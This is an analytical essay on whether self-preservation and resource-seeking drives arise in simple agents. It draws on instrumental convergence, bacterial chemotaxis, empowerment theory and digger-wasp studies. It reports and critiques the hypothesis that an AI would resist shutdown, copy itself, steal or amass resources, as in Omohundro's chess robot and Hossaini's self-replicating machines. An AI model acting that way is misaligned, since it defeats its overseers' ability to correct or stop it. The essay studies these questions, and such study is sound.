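# Self-preservation and resource-seeking in simple agents: do such drives appear before high intelligence?

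## The argument and its terms

Self-preservation and resource-seeking are among the most common behaviours in nature. Animals flee predators, avoid steep drops, store food and fight over territory. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also resist shutdown and gather resources, whatever task its designers had set it, because both help with almost any task. This prediction rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources.

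A less familiar argument begins at the other end of the scale of intelligence. In premises, it goes like this:

1. Simple animals and young children preserve themselves and seek resources.
2. Simple animals and young children are not very intelligent.
3. So self-preservation and resource-seeking do not require high intelligence.
4. So simple artificial agents may show the same drives.

If only very capable systems protect themselves, then weak systems are safe in this respect, but researchers can learn little from them about how more capable systems will behave. If weak systems protect themselves too, the problem starts earlier, but researchers can study it in machines they can easily switch off.

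The argument is hard to fault through line 3. Children are a debatable example, since they are unintelligent only by adult standards, but a single counterexample is enough to show that self-preservation does not require high intelligence, and a housefly dodging a hand is one. The step to line 4 is weaker. Spiders spin webs without much intelligence, but that is no reason to expect a simple robot to spin them. The argument needs a reason why self-preservation should carry over to machines when web-spinning does not. The natural reason is that survival is useful for nearly everything, while a web is useful for catching flies. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but it was developed for agents that can think ahead and may not apply to agents that can't.

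### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, which can be anything from a short lookup table to a long calculation. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For a chess-playing robot, winning games might be the final goal and buying a book on openings an instrumental one.

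Reward is a number that scores how well things are going for an agent. Learning shifts the agent's policy towards actions that brought more reward. The agent's goal can differ from its reward. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may end up wanting biscuits, wanting to please, or just sitting a lot.

Selection is the process by which variants that last longer or copy themselves more become more common. It involves no foresight or intention, yet it can produce a world full of creatures that look designed to survive. This appearance of design causes much of the confusion in this area.

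### The standard thesis

In the classic statement of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted a set of drives in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He described intelligent systems in terms taken from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. His running example is a robot whose only goal is chess. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that such a robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal, and resist its owner's attempts to turn it off.

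The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the thesis its name and usual form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence" and any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. His list of these goals overlaps a good deal with the earlier one.

| Goal | Reason in Omohundro | Reason in Bostrom |
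|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | Once off, a chess robot plays no more chess | An agent that is still around later can act to bring its goal about |
| Keeping the final goal unchanged | A different utility function would turn all future actions towards something else | An agent is likelier to achieve a goal later if it still has that goal |
| Improving itself | A better algorithm pays off for ever after | Better thinking leads to better decisions |
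| Becoming consistent | An agent with circular preferences wastes resources, and others can exploit it | No separate entry; he sees no strong general reason to iron out every inconsistency |
| Guarding its own measure of success | Raising the counter of games won does not win any games | Not on the list |
| Better technology | Not on the list; the 2008 paper has a drive to use resources efficiently | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values |
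| Gaining resources | Almost any goal goes better with more space, time, energy and matter | Advanced technology can turn basic resources to almost any purpose |

In the standard thesis, the agent itself must recognise that each of these reasons applies, so an agent that cannot foresee its own end cannot reason its way to self-preservation. Omohundro's talk assumes a system that can, to some degree, predict the results of its actions and reason from those predictions. Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence because he thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who set out to express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, likewise assume that a system with an incentive to preserve itself can predict what it would lose by being destroyed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing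 in Scientific American about a robot told to fetch coffee, calls its wish to stay in existence "not innate" but a logical consequence of its purpose.

These statements leave room for the argument from animals. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom sets a threshold for "sufficient" intelligence, so it could be quite low. Bostrom also treats intelligence as part of a sufficient condition, in which an agent with enough of it and a goal that reaches some way into the future has reason to stay alive. This allows for less intelligent agents that also protect themselves, so a beetle that plays dead neither contradicts his thesis nor gives it much support.

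The word "drive" is disputed. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, compares his instrumental subgoals to human and animal drives because agents act on both unless something contradicts them. Bostrom objects that the word suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for modern humans, yet nobody has a drive to do it. Hibbard (2014) prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions". They have a point about the psychology, but any comparison of wasps with software needs a word that leaves the cause open. "Drive" can be that word if it means a persistent tendency to act towards an outcome such as survival, whatever produces the tendency.

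### Agents that cannot afford to be rational

Omohundro first considered ideal agents, and in later work asked what happens when computation is scarce, as it always is. A fully rational agent would have to go through every possible sequence of future sensations and actions, which nothing in biology or engineering does. With S possible sensations, A possible actions and N steps to plan for, the number of operations in the straightforward calculation grows as N × S^N × A^N. For a toy agent with ten sensations, four actions and twenty steps, that is about 2 × 10^33 operations.

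His solution is to split the job between two parties. One is a *shaper*, which has a utility function U and beliefs P about how the world responds to actions. The other is a small machine that the shaper picks from a class C of machines within some computing budget. The small machine has an internal state x, a rule T for updating the state after each sensation, and a rule A for reading off an action from the state. The shaper chooses the pair of rules (A, T) in C that gives the largest value of

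Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)),

where S₁ to S_N are the sensations that the small machine receives and the sum runs over all the sequences it might receive. In words, the shaper asks how well things would go, on average, if it let this particular machine loose in the world. The machine itself never asks anything. It looks up what to do. Omohundro counts evolution, economies, parents and AI researchers as shapers.

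As the available computation grows, the best design changes in stages. With almost no computation, the best machine repeats one action forever, such as moving left, which works if the reward is always to the left. With a little more, it responds directly to what it senses but has no memory. At the next stage it can do simple learning, such as trying two levers to find out which gives more reward and then keeping to that one. It deliberates only after that, when it can build a model of its surroundings and reason about it. Systems that model and redesign themselves come later still.

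On this account, weak agents don't need to think ahead, because the shaper does it for them. Omohundro, the founder of the standard thesis, concludes that the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones. His example is an insect that avoids predators expertly although its actions are entirely pre-programmed, which is very nearly the argument from animals.

The difficulty is that the insect's self-protection now serves the shaper's utility function. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, and survival is normally a means to that end, but the end is not the insect's own. It is also the same for every animal on Earth, because a single process with a single criterion shaped them all. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals lead to the same subgoals, whereas species that run from predators look more like many ways of meeting one goal.

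Human designers do use different criteria. Suppose an engineer scores designs for a cleaning robot by how much floor they clean, and tests them in a house with stairs. Designs that avoid the stairs will win, because a robot that falls and breaks stops cleaning. This happens even if the engineer never thought about self-preservation. Testing in a bungalow would produce no stair avoidance. Omohundro's formula therefore predicts only the kinds of self-protection that helped under the conditions the shaper took into account. Real shapers also fall short of the ideal. Omohundro remarked in his talk that evolution can act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time.

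Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, makes a related complaint about the chess robot. It argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined them. The program compares positions on a board, and more computing power will not make the plug in the wall one of those positions. It seems right that a faster processor would not turn an ordinary chess engine murderous. The complaint has less force against a robot whose designers have given it a model of the room, which is closer to what Omohundro had in mind. It also does not apply to drives that a shaper put there, since a reflex can protect a machine from things that the machine does not represent. The complaint does show that an agent can be very strong at its task and still have no means of reasoning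 about its own survival.

### Three reasons to keep back from a cliff

If the foresight can be in either the agent or whatever shaped it, the behaviour alone does not reveal much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, distinguishes three sources of behaviour. An animal at the edge of a cliff can illustrate all three.

The animal may have an innate drive, meaning one that natural selection or a designer built in and that needs no learning. In that case, it finds the sight of a drop unpleasant and backs away the first time it meets an edge. Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, gives fear of heights as an example of an innate drive, along with avoiding pain and eating sweets, and thinks of such drives as terms in the brain's reward function.

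It may have a learned drive, acquired during its lifetime because the behaviour had good results. After a few painful falls from rocks and logs, it has come to avoid edges. Byrnes's own example is money, which he likes only because he has learned from experience that it gets him other things he likes.

An agent may instead have a reasoned subgoal, an instrumental goal that it adopts by working out the goal's consequences. For example, a hiker who has never fallen and feels no fear can still conclude that dying would prevent them from reaching the hut by evening.

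The same three versions are possible in machines. Many robot vacuum cleaners have a downward-facing sensor and a built-in rule to turn round when it no longer detects the floor, which is an innate drive in the plainest sense. Another robot might learn to avoid stairs in training because it stops receiving reward after a fall. A third might avoid them because it has a map, a plan and a model of what happens to robots that fall.

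The reasoner, the learner and the machine with the fixed rule all stop at the top of the stairs, but they behave differently when circumstances change. If there is a valuable prize at the bottom of a short, harmless drop, the reasoner goes over at once, the learner starts to do so after some lucky accidents, and the machine with the fixed rule never does. If a hand reaches for the off switch, only the reasoner can work out, with no experience of switches, that being switched off would also stop it from finishing the job. A built-in aversion to edges doesn't protect against this. Warnings about advanced AI are mostly about novel threats like this one, so evidence that an animal has an innate fear of cliffs, snakes or shadows is only weakly relevant to them.

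The standard thesis is about what agents pursue as a means to an end, but an innate drive may not serve any goal the animal has. Byrnes gives the example of people who are quick to anger. Their temper may well protect them, because others learn not to provoke them, but they don't lose it for that reason and may never have understood the advantage. An animal can likewise fear heights without having any further goal that the fear serves. Bostrom acknowledges that humans usually value survival as a final goal. If so, human self-preservation is a poor example of the thesis, which is about agents that pursue survival without valuing it for its own sake.

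Ruling out planning or learning helps to show where a behaviour comes from. Very simple or very young animals cannot plan, so their behaviour is probably not a reasoned subgoal. Learning can be ruled out when the lesson would come too late. As Byrnes notes, the penalty for being in the wrong place is often rare and fatal, and an animal killed by a fall cannot learn from it. Animals can still learn from milder versions of a danger, however, and in many real cases it is open to dispute whether a behaviour is built in or learned. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes is answering, thinks that much of what Byrnes calls innate comes from very early learning.

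The term "innate" also needs care. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, describes how the twentieth-century dispute over instinct and learning ended in a consensus that behaviour develops through complex interactions of organism, inheritance and experience. Some scientists and philosophers have stopped using the concept of instinct, but Dhein thinks it is worth keeping. The cliff example requires only that the animal did not learn its caution by being rewarded for it. The animal may still have needed light, movement and a normal infancy to develop that caution.

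### Three claims in one argument

The numbered argument therefore bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

*The behaviour occurs at low intelligence.* Observation can settle this if observers don't read too much into what they see. Bostrom, for example, mentions people who say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. A creature that moves away from heat may be protecting itself, or it may just be moving away from heat, which happens to be harmful.

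The claim that a behaviour occurs because it is instrumentally useful depends on what it is useful for. If it means useful to the animal for some goal the animal has, then learned drives and reasoned subgoals can qualify, but most innate drives cannot. If it means useful for the reproduction of the animal's ancestors, innate drives easily qualify, but so does a spider's web, and the special connection between survival and nearly every goal is no longer part of the explanation.

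*The same cause would act in machines.* Each source of these drives requires different conditions. Selection requires variants that copy themselves or that somebody copies. Learning from reward requires a training environment in which damage or shutdown reduces reward. Reasoning requires a model of the world that includes the agent. Bostrom is sceptical about the most obvious route from animals to machines. He expects an evolved alien to have motives concerning food, injury and predators, but says that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things".

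The word "may" in line 4 is also ambiguous. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong one, that it very likely would. They find good evidence for the weak claim but several unstated assumptions behind the strong one, including that realistic AIs will have fairly simple utility functions. For simple agents, the weak claim is easy to satisfy, since a designer can build in such a drive by fitting a stair sensor to a robot vacuum cleaner. The strong claim, that simple agents will tend to acquire such drives without anyone intending it, is the one that would matter for safety, and examples such as a fly dodging a hand do not establish it.

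## Bacteria and thermostats

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, yet it swims towards food and away from some poisons. Biologists understand the mechanism in more detail than that of almost any other behaviour. If resource-seeking and self-preservation can exist without intelligence, they should be easiest to see in a single cell.

### How *E. coli* climbs a sugar gradient

Each cell has six to eight flagella, stiff corkscrew-shaped filaments that each have a motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles, ending up facing in a new, roughly random direction. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, put the average run at about one second and the average tumble at a tenth of a second.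 The cell can't steer and can control only how soon it tumbles.

Suppose that a run happens to take it towards a source of sugar.

1. More sugar binds to receptors on the cell's surface, and this makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. With CheA less active, less CheY carries phosphate.
3. CheY that carries phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them likelier to turn clockwise. With less of it about, the motors go on turning counterclockwise and the run lasts longer.
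4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. Tumbling returns to its usual rate even if the sugar level stays high.

The tags act as a short memory. Their number reflects how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, the binding reflects how much there is now, and the motors respond to the difference. A cell in an even solution of sugar therefore tumbles about as often as a cell in none. After a small, sudden rise in an attractant, the response begins within 0.2 seconds, peaks at 0.4 seconds and ends after about four. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

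Only a steep fall in sugar has the opposite effect. In the wild, a cell heading the wrong way mostly tumbles at its normal rate, and it makes progress because runs in the right direction last longer. If runs towards the sugar averaged 1.5 seconds and runs away from it 1 second, a cell swimming at 30 micrometres per second would get 15 micrometres closer with each pair of runs. That is enough to bring a population of cells to the sugar, although no cell records where the sugar is.

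This mechanism does not look ahead, but some biologists do credit bacteria with prediction, and *The cognitive cell* collects evidence for it. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium first encounters warmth and later, in the gut, low oxygen. Heat alone switches on its genes for coping with low oxygen, as *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes. But when researchers bred *E. coli* through repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen, the link between the two responses disappeared over the generations. So the cell does prepare for the future, but through a link that natural selection produced. This matches Omohundro's division of labour between a shaper and a small machine, with selection as the shaper and the cell as the machine.

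### What the cell is following

The receptors of *E. coli* detect certain molecules, and the steering works in the same way whether or not the cell gets fed. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, recount the experiments that made biologists doubt that the cell is looking for food. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest and ignores others that it digests well. He also described mutants that could still feed on a chemical but no longer swam towards it.

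Later studies found that *E. coli* does move towards glycerol, one of the foods that Adler thought it ignored. Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, is not attracted to indigestible copies of the foods that attract it, which suggests that its metabolism helps determine where it goes. Even in *E. coli*, attractants usually match food well. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which the strongest attractants within a class of chemicals were also the ones that bacteria preferred to consume. Selection explains both the match and the exceptions, since a receptor for a molecule that isn't food does no harm if the cell rarely meets that molecule without food nearby.

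The drive is therefore innate, and it is directed towards particular molecules that have usually meant food. Building and running the swimming machinery takes up to several per cent of the cell's protein and energy, and *E. coli* makes less of it when it already has a rich source of carbon. A well-fed bacterium puts less into searching and more into growth, unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, which always has a use for more resources.

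Self-protection in *E. coli* is just as piecemeal. The cell swims away from extreme acidity and toxic levels of some ions, but not reliably from heat. In *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli*, Paulick, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2017) found that cells with no attractants around them always headed for the warmer side. The response weakened above 30°C but never reversed, even when the researchers raised the temperature from 39°C to 42°C. When the water contained the amino acid serine, cells gathered from both sides at an intermediate temperature, roughly the one at which they grow best. The same receptors and motors produce both results. A cell with a general aversion to damage would avoid harmful heat even without serine.

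### The thermostat

A cell that swims to its best temperature is regulating its temperature, much as a thermostat regulates a room's by switching a heater. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, use the thermostat in *The Road to Wanting* as one of the simplest things whose behaviour resembles wanting. Their thermostat turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It doesn't need to represent the temperature as a number, because two strips of different metals, welded together, bend as they warm up and trip a switch.

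A thermostat keeps a house's temperature steady through cold snaps and heatwaves, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it cannot predict, search through possible actions or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. It also does nothing to protect itself. If the house catches fire, it just turns on the air conditioning, and it has no sensor to detect someone unscrewing it from the wall.

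A thermostat can control temperature only while it is running, so the chess robot's reason for staying switched on applies to it too. But the thermostat cannot reason this out, and its designer had no need to build in self-protection, because people look after thermostats and replace them when they break. Steady pursuit of a goal is therefore not enough to produce self-preservation.

*E. coli* is hardly more intelligent than a thermostat. It has a few seconds of memory, but an engineer could easily add that to a thermostat without making it any more likely to avoid damage. The important difference is in their histories. Cells that swam into acid left fewer descendants, so the cells alive today mostly swim away from it. Thermostats undergo no similar selection, except that buyers prefer ones that last, and a manufacturer can meet that demand with a sturdy case instead of self-protective behavior.

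The comparison is a reason not to move quickly from line 3 to line 4 of the argument from animals. A thermostat, the simplest artificial goal-seeker in most homes, has no drive to preserve itself or seek resources, and making it a little smarter would not obviously give it one.

### One quantity for every organism

On this view, survival depends on separate feedback loops for such things as sugar, acid and temperature, and every species has its own set. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, asked whether a single quantity could replace them all. They start from the problem that death gives evolution little feedback, because each animal dies only once and populations are often small. An organism would do better with some local signal that indicated, during its life, which situations were promising.

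Their examples of such signals are sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Sugar lets the bacterium live longer and so reach more places, rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more things to do. All three increase the number of things the agent could bring about, which the proposed quantity, empowerment, measures directly.

Empowerment is the channel capacity between a sequence of actions and the state that results. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that a line can carry from sender to receiver. Here the agent's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what arrives. For an agent in state s that is about to take n actions,

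E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the state after the last of them, and the maximum runs over all the ways of distributing probability among the action sequences. I stands for mutual information, which is how much the final state reveals about the actions that led to it. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same result, the result reveals nothing and empowerment is zero.

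The 2005 definition uses the agent's sensor reading instead of the state of the world, so control that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Many later papers use the state itself. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies the measure to groups of agents, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) adapts it to measure how much influence a person has when a robot is also acting.

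The formula simplifies in a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one outcome. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Here the remaining uncertainty is zero, so only the uncertainty about the final state counts. Its maximum is log₂ of the number of reachable states, which occurs when all of them are equally likely.

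### A five-by-five grid

Suppose an agent on a board of 25 squares has five actions: move up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. Once dead, it stays dead whichever action it takes.

| Where the agent is | States reachable in one step | Empowerment in bits | States reachable in two steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
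| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Dead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, it moves inwards from a corner. With a horizon of one step, it can stop at any of the nine inner squares, since they all score 2.32, but with a horizon of two steps, only the centre has the top score of 3.70. If one square is a deadly pit, the agent will avoid it without being programmed to treat death as bad, because the pit scores zero and standing still always scores more. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, mentions this effect in a footnote about predators, noting that when an animal is dead, all its actions have the same result.

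Resource-seeking follows from the same count. Two steps from the centre, an agent with enough battery charge for one move can reach only 5 squares. With charge for two moves it could reach 13, so the extra charge is worth 1.38 bits even before the agent has a destination. In a similar case in the companion paper, an agent on an open grid with a horizon of five steps has 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that it can see and push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. A box it cannot move lowers empowerment slightly by getting in the way.

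This is very close to instrumental convergence without the final goals. Jacob Cannell, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, treats the two ideas as the same principle and extends it to animals and infants. One important difference is that the chess robot seeks options because they help it win at chess, while the agent on the grid has no further use for its options and stays at the centre once it gets there. If selection did give organisms a preference for empowerment, options would be useful to their genes, but the organisms would pursue options for their own sake.

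### Behaving as if

In a survey also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) turned the proposal into an explicit claim about biology, the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. It holds that evolution has produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". They give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle in mind and haven't worked out how it would help them reproduce.

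An organism can behave as if it were maximising its empowerment without calculating it, just as a marble in a bowl behaves as if it were minimising its height but computes nothing. *E. coli* could hardly compute its empowerment. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 action sequences to consider, and the cell has only a few proteins and some methyl tags to do it with. Salge and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from a stronger one, in which the organism actually calculates the quantity, and they do not propose the stronger one for living things.

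It isn't clear that *E. coli* fits even the weaker version. A cell that climbs a gradient of something it can't digest spends energy and gains no options. A cell that keeps heading for warmth at 42°C doesn't seem to be maximising anything very general. Evolution may well have fitted the cell to its usual surroundings, where indigestible attractants are rare, so that the behaviour raises empowerment on average. But the particular molecules listed in Adler's results are what one would expect from separate evolved feedback loops, and empowerment adds little to the explanation.

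The hypothesis is also hard to refute. It exempts organisms that have a specific goal, and a hungry animal arguably has one most of the time. Its predictions depend on which actions, sensors and horizon the modeller picks. On the five-by-five grid, an agent with a horizon of eight steps can reach all 25 squares from anywhere, so every living position scores 4.64 bits and the preference for the centre disappears. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis may be unsuitable for experiments in its general form and that researchers would have to apply it case by case.

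Engineers, however, can program a machine to calculate its empowerment and increase it. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) built such a controller, which balances a simulated upside-down pendulum without any reward for doing so. They add that it remains unclear how well the principle works in general, and that the difficulty of the calculation had largely confined earlier work to simple cases. Such a machine would avoid being disabled if its model covered that possibility. But it would do so because its designer chose empowerment as its final goal, so it is not evidence that machines with other goals would come to behave the same way.

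Klyubin and his colleagues call empowerment universal because it is defined for anything with sensors and actions, including the thermostat. If heating, cooling and doing nothing lead to three distinguishable readings, the thermostat has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, every action leads to the same reading and its empowerment falls to zero, as it would for a dead organism, but the thermostat keeps heating. Empowerment measures how much a machine stands to lose, but the machine may have nothing that responds to the loss.

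### Agency before intelligence

In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), Ali Hossaini, who works in the engineering department at King's College London, draws a more alarming conclusion from bacteria. He thinks the debate about AI risk has focused on the wrong property. He argues that intelligence does not motivate anything by itself, but agency, the capacity for independent and self-interested decisions, does. Evolution produced agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced much intelligence, and he sees no reason why machines could not also acquire agency first.

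He adapts his definition of an agent from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. An agent makes the components that keep its own chemistry going (it is "autocatalytic"), can reproduce, and captures energy to do work. A bacterium meets all three conditions. It falls apart without a constant supply of energy, so on his view survival is built into what it does. A software agent works towards goals that somebody else has set, and he accepts that this describes all current systems.

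The threat, then, would come from machines that crossed over. Hossaini cites a crude robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If a machine like that could also produce its own replacements, he argues, it could spread like an invasive species and do widespread harm "without intelligence". He calls such machines biodigital agents and proposes several precautions:

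- engineering standards that limit the capacity of machines to take energy directly from their surroundings
- energy audits of digital systems, to look for agency that has emerged unnoticed
- a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial signals, which would watch for odd patterns in flows of energy and information
- plans for containment, borrowed from the control of epidemics

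The point about evolutionary order is sound, and the conditional claim about machines seems right too. A robot that refuelled and copied itself could be a serious nuisance even if it were only as intelligent as a zebra mussel. But the argument depends on metabolism, which present software lacks. A bacterium has to keep working to stay intact, while a program on a disk stays intact without doing anything, and people supply its hardware and electricity. The thermodynamic reason that survival is built into organisms therefore does not apply to present software.

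Metabolism would not be enough either. Egbert and colleagues simulated about the simplest cell that could steer by its own metabolism. It has no sensors, but the more it has of a molecule that its metabolism produces, the more likely it is to tumble. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles on the spot while a hungry one swims off, and the cells collect where food is plentiful. If the wiring were reversed, so that the molecule made tumbling less likely, the cell would linger where it starves. In nature, the right wiring comes from selection among cells that reproduce with variations, so a self-fuelling machine would need either a similar history or a designer who wired it that way.

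Hossaini is also too quick to object that intelligence does not motivate, because the standard thesis doesn't require it to. That argument starts from externally assigned goals, such as the one Omohundro's chess robot gets from its owner, so it still applies to systems that lack biological agency.

Inspectors could measure compliance with the proposed limit on energy harvesting, which they couldn't do with most rules about machine motives. But the limit is too broad. Hossaini equates taking energy from the surroundings with being autocatalytic, yet a solar garden lamp takes in energy and cannot reproduce itself. A narrower rule against machines that both fuel and reproduce themselves would fit his argument better.

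Even that rule would miss harmful agents that rely on others to process energy, and one of Hossaini's own examples is such an agent. He lists smallpox among the things that do widespread harm without intelligence, yet smallpox is a virus, and he begins his argument by saying that viruses are not alive because they do not process energy. They use the metabolism of the cells they infect. Software that copied itself from computer to computer would similarly use other people's electricity. No standard for energy-harvesting machines would apply to it, although his audits and containment plans might. Hossaini places computer viruses on the border between the two kinds of agent. As far as he knows, they do not mutate on their own, but he thinks that if they did, their ways of reproducing could become dangerously unpredictable.

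## Digger wasps and other insects

A honeybee's brain contains about a million neurons, whereas a bacterium has none. Many insects can learn, remember places and change their behaviour when they are hungry. It is harder to tell how much of their apparent purpose is real. For decades, philosophers and computer scientists usually answered that question with a story about a digger wasp.

### The wasp and the cricket

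A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks a burrow with food for young she will never meet. She stings and paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance, leaves it there while she goes inside for a moment, then comes out and pulls it in. In an 1879 book, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

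In 1963 the engineer D. E. Wooldridge retold the story and compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

Fabre also reported results from two other colonies of the same species. In the second colony, after he had moved a wasp's cricket two or three times, she seized it by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow without first going in to inspect. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At a third site the next day, the wasps repeated the inspection every time he moved the cricket.

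Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces how later accounts came to omit these results. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, already left out the second colony, but in the same paragraph it reported that George and Elizabeth Peckham had repeated the test on an American *Sphex*, which did learn to pull its prey straight in. Wooldridge omitted this, along with Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Cognitive scientists then quoted him as if every *Sphex* wasp behaved like those in the first colony. Keijzer suggests that the story survived partly because it suited opposite sides. Fabre, who rejected evolution, could use it to separate instinct from the human mind, while Wooldridge could use it to suggest that human minds are mechanical too.

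The tests that Keijzer collects vary widely:

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the check forty times |
| Fabre, second colony | Same species | The first wasp stopped after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams | American *Sphex* | One wasp, tested on three days, stopped after seven repeats at most |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats |
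| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Repeating the check may be useful. Brockmann thought so because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp drags it in backwards, and Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round. A wasp that breaks the routine may not have understood anything, since a fixed rule such as "after several failures, skip a step" would produce the same behaviour. The cricket test is therefore a poor measure of purpose, whether the wasp repeats the check or skips it.

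Baerends found better evidence of flexibility in the same wasps that repeated themselves up to twenty times. Each female looks after several burrows at once and visits them without food before deciding how much to bring. Baerends changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that one visit could affect how many caterpillars the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next.

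The wasp's resource-seeking responds to her larvae's needs, and the caterpillars do nothing for her own survival. Natural selection easily explains this behaviour. Instrumental convergence would explain it only if she wanted her larvae to thrive and gathered food for that reason, which none of these tests can show.

### Planning by degrees

In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares include the second colony when they tell the wasp story, which is one step in their argument about why evolution keeps producing animals that seem to want things. They say the wasps that broke the routine behaved as though they could learn from failure, although nobody can read the wasps' neurons to check.

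Two drivers illustrate their argument. One has memorised the turns for a single journey, such as a sharp left at the gas station. The other has learned a map and can plan a route between places they have never driven between. An animal gains in the same way if it can update a picture of the world from experience, predict the effects of its actions, imagine a better situation and search for a way to reach it. It does not need to do any of these well. Even a little prediction helps if it gets the animal past an obstacle that a fixed routine could not, so selection can build up the ability in small steps.

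Yudkowsky and Soares use animals to illustrate the steps. A spider has perhaps fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, and it probably builds its web from a nearly fixed recipe. A beaver may be able to treat a leak in its dam as a problem to solve by whatever means work. If rotten twigs break, it may learn to pick twigs that look different. They also argue that, because brains use energy, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's if flexible thinking helped only at the human level.

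They admit that they are not experts on beavers and are speculating, and that an entomologist might know of an insect that does everything they credit to the beaver. Their general argument could still hold, since it is only that planning is useful in small amounts. The mouse example is less convincing. A mouse's larger brain must have been worth the energy, but the extra neurons could have gone into finer senses or better control of a larger body rather than planning.

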